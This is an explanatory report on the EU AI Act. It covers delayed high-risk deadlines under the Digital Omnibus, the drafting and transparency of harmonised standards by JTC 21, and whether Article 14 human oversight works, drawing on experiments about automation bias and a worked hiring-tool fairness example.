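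A prohibited practice can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Authorities could enforce the original bans from 2 August 2025. In early 2026, a year after those bans took effect, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that no authority had announced any action. It described the enforcement powers as highly scattered, with several authorities responsible for different bans. The bans may still have had some effect, since companies may have withdrawn products quietly.

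### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Sources disagree about when legislators adopted it. The Official Journal dates Parliament's position to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June, followed by signature on 8 July and publication on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. That date is a mistake, because Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), is also dated 16 June.

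| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans; AI literacy | No delay; weaker literacy duty since July 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter on general-purpose models; most penalties | No delay |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 50 | No general delay |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | New bans; four extra months for marking |
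| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | Delay from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Delay from 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | No delay |

The software company therefore has until December 2027 to meet the requirements for its ranking tool, and possibly longer, because the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if the provider significantly changes its design after the starting date. According to the European Parliament and Council, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. If the company launched the tool in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version to private recruiters for years without a conformity assessment. Frequent software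 updates may limit this advantage in practice, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it.

Besides changing the timetable, the law weakened the AI literacy duty, which had required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not become high-risk unless its failure would endanger people.

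Legislators moved machinery to a list of products to which the AI Act's main requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Workers near an AI-controlled machine should in theory be as safe as before, but this now depends on how well the Commission writes the new rules. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where existing safety law gives equivalent protection.

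Other changes strengthened enforcement. The AI Office alone now supervises many systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same provider or another company in its group. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that refuse to comply with its decisions. If the developer of a large language model sold a ranking tool built on that model, the AI Office would supervise the tool. The software company in the example uses someone else's model, so it would normally answer to a national authority.

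The official justification for the delay is that the standards and oversight bodies needed to apply the rules weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission originally asked for the high-risk standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a new one in August 2025. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Legislators argued that starting on time would have raised companies' costs and could have made the rules less effective. The argument is strongest for systems that need an outside assessment, because a provider can't book one if no suitable body exists.

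The case for delay is weaker for the requirements themselves. Standards are voluntary, and companies had known since 2024 that they would have to check their data for bias and document their systems. Job applicants, who had no part in the missed deadlines, must now wait longer for those protections, although existing discrimination and data protection law still covers them.

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the law from the opposite side. She thought the AI Act regulated too much and demanded too much of high-risk systems. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. Her assessment is largely accurate for listed uses such as hiring, where the main requirements in Articles 9 to 15 are almost unchanged, but it understates the changes for machinery and the powers of the AI Office.

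The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties only after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Legislators instead made those the fixed start dates. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the planned standards, on quality management. If the others are not ready in time, the duties will start without them unless legislators amend the Act again.

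## What do the technical standards require, and who writes them?

Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU legislators have set only the essential requirements for a product and left the technical details to the European standards bodies. JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for the technical details under the AI Act.

### From request to Official Journal

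A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission. The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and replaced that request in 2025 with a version that fits the final law. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes ten subjects the standards should cover, including risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity. The request leaves out the duties for general-purpose AI models.

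Experts in JTC 21's working groups then write a draft. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in a February 2026 letter that seven of its officials follow this work, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems early, but they have no vote and do not write the text. The working groups send their drafts to the Commission before the public enquiry.

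During the enquiry, anyone can comment on the draft through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote on it. The draft passes only if enough of them vote for it, both by simple count and when votes are weighted by population. A second, formal vote normally follows before CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard.

The Commission then assesses the finished text. Under its checklist, a standard should agree with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins only then. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

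If the standards are inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards.

### Missed deadlines and current status

The standards had shown early signs of missing their 2025 deadlines. In 2024 the JRC noted that experts were struggling to agree even on the scope of some standards. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials and JRC staff reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

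The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with a JTC 21 task group, warned of delays in April 2025 but still expected drafts to enter public enquiry one after another over the summer. The first draft, on quality management, entered enquiry only in the autumn. By then, CEN and CENELEC had set a new target of the last quarter of 2026.

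The table shows the latest reported stage of each standard. It combines ETUC's February newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026); CEN-CENELEC's mid-2026 update, *European standards supporting the AI Act*; and a July list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). "EN" marks a finished European standard and "prEN" a draft.

| Subject | Document | Article of the AI Act | Latest reported stage |
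|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | 17 | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Public enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026; under development in July |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | Working draft in March 2026; under development in July |
| Logging (with ISO and IEC) | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | 12 | Public enquiry until 10 February 2026; under development in July |
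| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | 12, 13 and 14 | With the Commission in early 2026; under development in July |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229, part 2 in the February numbering | 15 | Due to go to the Commission in February 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | 15 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy of language processing | prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | 15 | Approved with comments by February 2026; under development in July |
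| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | Under development in July 2026 |

JTC 21 reorganised prEN 18229. In February, one part covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and a second covered accuracy and robustness. By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had their own part. Accuracy and robustness no longer appeared on the Luxembourg list, which includes only major projects.

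By July the committee had published 18 documents, including a standard on the competences of professional AI ethicists. For now, only EN 18286 offers a presumption of conformity, so a company does not gain one by employing a certified ethicist.

### EN 18286, the first standard

EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. When the public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, the draft had failed on both the number of national bodies in favour and the weighted population, and had drawn 1,288 comments. JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with the remaining disputes, and the national bodies then held a formal vote. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.

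The final text is for sale, but the free preview of the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), contains the introduction and full table of contents. These show the general structure, although the final version may differ after so many comments. The right-hand column below applies the headings to the software company that sells the ranking tool, using illustrative examples that are not quoted from the standard.

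| Clause of the draft | Subjects | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | Legal requirements, scope, compliance strategy, documents | List the articles that apply to the tool and plan how to meet them |
| 5. Management responsibility | Quality policy, roles and authorities | Name the manager who can stop a release |
| 6. Planning | Risks to the quality system itself, quality objectives | Set a target for how quickly staff investigate complaints |
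| 7. Support | Resources, competence, communication | Train the engineers who test for bias |
| 8. Product realisation | Risks, life cycle, design, testing, data, environmental sustainability, product documentation | Test the tool before the sale and file the results |
| 9. Operation and control | Monitoring, supply chain, changes, serious incidents, nonconformities | Retest the tool when the developer updates the language model inside it |
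| 10. Performance evaluation | Review, improvement, planning of changes | Check each year whether the procedures work |

Clause 8 has a subsection on environmental sustainability, a subject that legislators otherwise left mostly to voluntary codes. The subsection takes up about a page of the 55-page draft.

Annex A, which is two pages long and labelled "informative", covers consultation with the people a system affects. An informative annex gives guidance, and a company can conform to the standard without following it. The software company could therefore build its whole quality system without speaking to any job applicants. Article 17 does not require consultation, so JTC 21 did not weaken a legal duty by making it optional. However, the expert group had asked for consultation in 2019, when it listed stakeholder participation under its fairness requirement.

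The standard also covers less of the AI Act than some descriptions suggest. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything" but names only Article 17. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC wrote that the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. It addresses them as areas for which a quality system needs procedures. Following the standard gives a company good evidence that it has a procedure for finding bias, but Articles 9, 10 and 15 govern whether its tool is fair enough to sell, and the standards for those articles are not finished.

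Even the legal benefit for Article 17 may be uncertain. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption of conformity as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which would leave out Article 17. It still cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal later. A national authority is unlikely to ignore a standard that the Commission has approved, but a company facing a large fine might want more legal certainty.

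### The drafts on risk, data, bias, robustness and cybersecurity

JTC 21's working documents are confidential, so the public knows about the other standards mainly from short summaries and the JRC's account of what they should contain.

The JRC's main demand was that the standards address risks to people. Existing international standards mostly protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI. Under that approach, the software company could treat age discrimination as a risk to its reputation and insure against it, whereas the AI Act requires it to reduce the harm to the applicants. The Commission rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for Article 17 partly because it used a different concept of risk. Addressing risks to people is probably the most practical meaning "human-centric" has acquired so far, though the JRC did not use the phrase for it.

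**Risk management.** The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, with explicit attention to vulnerable people. ETUC reports that the draft includes methods for deciding whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk. Such a method would require the provider to show its reasoning, but the JRC did not expect the standard to prescribe particular measures for every system.

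The draft standard on datasets defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. It applies to the data that a provider uses to train, validate and test a system. The JRC wanted providers to keep evidence of why they chose a particular measure.

The draft standard on bias covers bias in datasets and bias from the design of the algorithm, but only where the provider or deployer did not intend it. It would not cover an employer who deliberately set a tool to reject older people, though discrimination law would still apply. In a five-week consultation on the March draft, ETUC proposed more guidance on reducing bias.

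**Accuracy and robustness.** Robustness means that a system keeps working properly despite errors, faults or inconsistencies. For the ranking tool, one test might be whether an applicant's position changes when the same CV is submitted in a different file format. The JRC wrote that standards may not be able to set accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or specify how every provider should measure robustness. It said they should instead contain general rules for choosing suitable measures and proving that they work.

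Little is public about the draft standard on cybersecurity. The JRC expected it to combine technical and organisational measures and to reuse some controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family, the established standards for information security. Ordinary controls will not be enough, because Article 15 also covers attacks specific to AI, such as planting false examples in the training data.

The JRC thought a logging standard could define a minimum for all systems, such as recording times, software versions and users' decisions. The log would then include a recruiter's decision to overrule the ranking tool. Each provider would still have to work out which further events to record.

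### A worked example: who sets the limit on unfair rejections?

Suppose the software company adds a cut-off to its ranking tool, so recruiters never see CVs ranked below it. Before selling the tool, the company runs it on 1,000 past applications from people whom experienced recruiters had judged qualified. The numbers are invented.

| | Under 55 | 55 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants in the test | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
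| Applicants the tool rejects | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Share rejected | 10% | 25% | 13% |

The tool is two and a half times as likely to reject a qualified applicant aged 55 or over as a younger one. A company that looked only at the overall error rate of 13% might miss this, because most of the people in the test are younger.

The next table follows the fairness requirement from the 2019 guidelines down to the company's files.

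| Text | What it contains | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 guidelines | A voluntary requirement of fairness | Decides to compare age groups |
| Article 10 | A duty to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to act on it | Finds few older applicants in its training data and adds more |
| Article 9 | A duty to test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Chooses the share of qualified applicants rejected, and a maximum gap between groups |
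| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Measures of bias and of the quality of datasets | Checks that its measure and its test data are suitable |
| EN 18286 | Procedures for testing, data and documents | Assigns the test to named staff and has a manager review it |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation, including metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts and signed, dated test reports | Files the results and keeps them for ten years |

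An inspector could ask for the test report, see the 10% and the 25%, and find out who signed it. But none of the published texts sets a maximum acceptable gap. Article 9 requires a threshold but lets the provider choose it. The public summary of the bias draft mentions no limit, and the JRC's brief suggests that a general one is unlikely. EU discrimination law has no fixed percentage either, since courts decide case by case whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify it.

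The choice of threshold can decide whether the tool passes. If the company allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points, the tool fails, because the gap is 15. The company might instead require that qualified older applicants get past the cut-off at least 80% as often as younger ones. The same tool then passes, because the older applicants' rate of 75% is about 83% of the younger applicants' 90%. Both rules sound reasonable. The company has to choose before the test, which stops it from picking the more lenient rule after seeing the results, but experienced engineers can often roughly predict how their tool will perform.

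The size of the test matters too. If it had included only eight older applicants and the tool had rejected two, the rate would also be 25%. But a tool with a true error rate of 10% would reject at least two out of eight about one time in five, so the company could plausibly blame chance. Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data but sets no minimum number. The word "qualified" is also a problem. If the recruiters who judged the old applications were biased against older people, some good candidates never entered the test, and the real gap is larger than 15 points.

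Standards writers have good reasons not to set a single number. An error rate that is acceptable for a hiring tool would make little sense as a limit for a system that helps dispatch ambulances, and companies can treat a fixed number as a target to meet and then ignore. JTC 21 could still set a default for hiring and require a justification for any departure from it.

### Who sits in JTC 21

The members of JTC 21 could settle such a question, but outsiders can't readily find out whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies", and argued that large technology firms in particular had too many seats.

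The Commission replied that it had no official statistics on the members' employers and referred instead to a spring 2025 survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts who replied. The survey is too weak to settle the dispute. Of 195 eligible participants, 146 replied. If those four groups made up 74 of the 146, the smallest possible majority, their share of all 195 could be from 38% to 63%. "Independents" might also include consultants with corporate clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose whom they represent.

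A head count is also a poor measure of influence. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event in January, ETUC wrote that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. The 34 national bodies cast the votes, and ETUC does not have enough experts to send one to each. It can submit a formal opinion on a draft, but it described this right as "nice to have" with "limited teeth".

The EU pays for some representation. According to the Commission, ETUC receives on average €366,000 a year for its work on standards of all kinds, ANEC €1.37 million and the environmental group ECOS €833,000. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, received €1.65 million. This funding has given some of the groups a real role in the work. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on risk and quality management, ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and ANEC has experts in every working group.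 But ECOS seems only to monitor the work, so the environment has a weak advocate here as well.

The Commission also defended a strong role for industry, arguing that companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. These are fair reasons to include companies, but weaker reasons to keep the public from knowing which ones take part. Journalists could count the industry seats in the 2018 expert group, whose guidelines were voluntary, but outsiders can't do the same for JTC 21, whose work has legal effects.

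### The October 2025 shortcut

Pressure to finish the standards made the question of who influences them more urgent. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address comments from the enquiry in the next version.

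That last detail weakens the enquiry considerably. If a trade union spotted a serious gap in a draft and the national bodies approved the draft anyway, JTC 21 would publish the standard with the gap, and providers could rely on it until a revised version appeared. The small drafting group is a problem for organisations with few experts, which may follow a text for years and then have no seat in the group that settles the wording.

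CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the four EU-funded organisations, that all drafts would still go through the working groups and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. Further delay would also postpone protection for job applicants.

The one finished standard, on quality management, offers some reassurance. National bodies voted down the draft at the enquiry stage, so JTC 21 could not skip the formal vote and had to work through the comments first. The national bodies were evidently prepared to reject a text under time pressure, but they may be less willing as the December 2027 start date approaches.

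### Access to standards and the Ombudswoman's inquiry

Standards bodies earn money by selling their standards, which is in tension with the principle that people should be able to read the law. In 2016, in the *James Elliott Construction* case, the Court of Justice of the EU treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. On 5 March 2024 it went further, ruling that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had requested from the Commission.

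The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once their references are in the Official Journal. On that reading, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026. The drafts, minutes and lists of participants remain closed. The Commission argued that these have no legal effect yet and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

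There is some logic in this, since a draft binds nobody. But by the time the public can read a standard for free, the experts have made their choices, and changing them requires a formal objection or a new edition. People can read drafts during the enquiry, though under the shortcut their comments may come too late to change the first edition.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry into Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint on 26 September 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to declare their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

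The Commission's reply of 12 February 2026 rejected that model. The Commission's expert groups have conflict-of-interest rules that would exclude companies that sell AI systems, and JTC 21 needs those companies' knowledge. This is a good argument against copying the conflict rules, but it doesn't apply to a list of employers. The Commission also said it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive minutes directly. Five officials from the AI Office unit have logins for JTC 21's online folders, but the member list there shows only which national body appointed each expert.

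CEN and CENELEC sent their own answer, which the Commission attached. They cited their internal rules, under which working documents should stay within the participating organisations. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Readers who want details of any draft still have to ask their national standards body.

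Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the 2024 ruling dealt with finished standards and did not decide whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of getting more transparency from the standards bodies.

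The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She therefore rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's central claim that the Commission was failing in its duties.

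It did better on transparency. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission had already told Anjinho that CEN and CENELEC, as private organisations, were responsible for their own internal rules.

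## Does human oversight do what the law expects of it?

Human oversight is more closely connected to the phrase "human-centric AI" than any other requirement that JTC 21 has to turn into standards. The expert group put it in the first of its seven requirements in 2019, and the AI Act devotes Article 14 to it. The Digital Omnibus postponed the article but left its wording unchanged. Article 14 rests on the assumption that a person who understands a system and can overrule it will catch harm that the other requirements don't prevent. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption in hundreds of experiments, with mostly discouraging results.

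### What providers must build in

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, with the help of a suitable interface. Under the second, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The overseer is therefore a last line of defence against errors that are likely to be hard to spot, since the provider's tests missed them or its engineers couldn't remove them.

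Under the third paragraph, the safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The company that sells the ranking tool could hide the ranking until a recruiter has recorded an opinion of the application. Or it could tell the recruitment agency to have a second recruiter read the rejected CVs, which would shift most of the work to the agency.

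The fourth paragraph lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the software company might provide |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies | Test results by age group, and an alert when the share of rejections jumps |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | A practice session that includes deliberately wrong rankings |
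| Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 80 compares applicants and is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that restores a rejected applicant without a manager's approval |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop control that holds all pending rejections until someone has read them |

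The second ability is only to remain aware of automation bias, and the article doesn't require anyone to show that this awareness reduces the bias. All five abilities also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

An inspector can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but it is much harder to establish whether a tired recruiter would press it at the right moment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

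The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because two reviewers who each wrongly confirm half of all false matches will both confirm only a quarter of them if they judge independently, but half if the second copies the first.

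The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the settings in which a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

### What deployers must do

Article 14 would achieve little if the agency assigned oversight to someone untrained. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

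The same article entitles people outside the oversight process to some information. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must tell people when a system with a listed use makes, or helps to make, decisions about them, so the agency would have to inform its applicants even if a recruiter always had the final say.

Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no limit on an overseer's workload. If the agency receives 2,000 applications a week and assigns one recruiter, working 40 hours, to oversee the tool, the recruiter has 72 seconds for each application, even with no breaks or other duties. Spending five minutes on each would take about 167 hours a week, which is more than four full-time recruiters' work. An authority could argue that one recruiter lacks the "necessary support", but the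 law gives no figure for how much support is necessary.

The article also requires logs from the system but doesn't specify how a deployer should prove that its overseers are competent. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. But a chart can't show whether the person in a role has the time or authority to overrule the system.

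### The draft standard on oversight

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3, but JTC 21 did not separate it from the other subjects as soon as it reorganised prEN 18229. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project entry from Serbia's standards body, still combined oversight with transparency.

DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. The draft has therefore moved past the development stage shown in Luxembourg's July list, but it does not yet provide a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42105, a separate international guidance document, was in its final ballot in February, according to ETUC, and Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July.

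According to its public scope statement, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. It is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so its main audience is the software company, although the recruitment agency employs the overseers.

DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft but publishes the table of contents for free. The headings are much more practical than Article 14. They divide oversight into three types: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Other headings cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time intervention isn't technically feasible. That last heading will matter for AI agents that take many steps quickly.

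Two headings in the draft address weak points in the law. "Testing for automation bias" is separate from "Awareness of automation bias", so the draft goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. Such a test would be most useful with a pass mark, such as a minimum share of wrong recommendations that overseers must catch. The part on biometric identification includes mechanisms to keep reviewers independent and technical barriers against using unreviewed matches.

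### Green's case against oversight policies

A standard for human oversight makes sense only if people can meet it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021), a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubted that they can. He examined 41 documents, including laws, proposed laws, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful".

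Green found two flaws in these policies. The first is that most evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight the policies require. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often departed from algorithmic advice, but in several jurisdictions they did so to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

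An override that lengthens detention isn't always a mistake, because the judge may have information that the algorithm lacks. The racial gap between defendants with equal scores is harder to justify. In a more encouraging case that Green mentioned, staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Oversight can therefore work in some places, but legislators can't assume that it will.

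The second flaw is that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems acceptable. Green's best evidence is two American cases in which the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing on the grounds that judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. If judges use that freedom badly, the safeguard provides little protection.

Green proposed "institutional oversight" instead. A public agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. It could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. The AI Act partly meets this demand because it combines oversight with duties on risk, data and accuracy. But Article 14 doesn't explicitly require evidence that overseers catch errors, and the Act has no general requirement for public approval.

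### What the experiments measured

Green's examples came mostly from government. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) offers a broader test. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two on the same task. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in these experiments, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a recruiter would with the ranking tool.

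Hedges' g measures the gap between two average results, divided by the typical spread of results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The results differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination fell short of the better performer by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination came out 0.19 ahead, though a gain of that size could be due to chance. Overseeing a hiring tool is a decision task, the type in which the combination did worse.

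The relative ability of people and the AI mattered even more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment described by Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. In the same experiment, people classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the help of an AI that was also 73% accurate. They probably knew enough about birds to recognise when the AI was wrong.

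An overseer can correct many errors and still make the overall result worse. Suppose the ranking tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A recruiter corrects 40 of the wrong ones but also overturns 90 of the 900 right ones. Errors rise from 100 to 150. A recruiter who corrected the same 40 but overturned only 18 right ones would reduce errors to 78.

The task gets harder as the tool improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the recruiter still spots 40% of the errors, the recruiter makes eight corrections. Overturning nine of the 980 right recommendations would then do more harm than good.

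Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis did not use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The same researchers have since covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse the experiments. Its results in October were similar.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
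| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The 2026 figures need some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the last row is based on a small part of the evidence. The authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many experiments probably used models weaker than today's. Stronger models may widen the gap, since the 2024 losses occurred where the AI was better than people.

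Neither analysis directly tests whether oversight prevents harm, which is the aim of Article 14. The experiments mostly measured average performance. An overseer who reverses several good decisions and one that would have killed a patient lowers the average but may still be well worth having. When the law requires a person to decide, the comparison with people alone is more relevant, and the combinations of people and AI did well in that comparison.

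### The experiment on discriminatory advice

The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested one of those harms more directly. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues examined whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay money someone had lent them. The researchers used these results to train simple prediction models. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

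In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some decided alone, while others received advice from the fair or the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed in the sums or how much the applicant had repaid. The researchers told those advised by the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

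The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The warning made no visible difference, which casts doubt on a legal requirement based on awareness. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences, so human oversight can also add discrimination.

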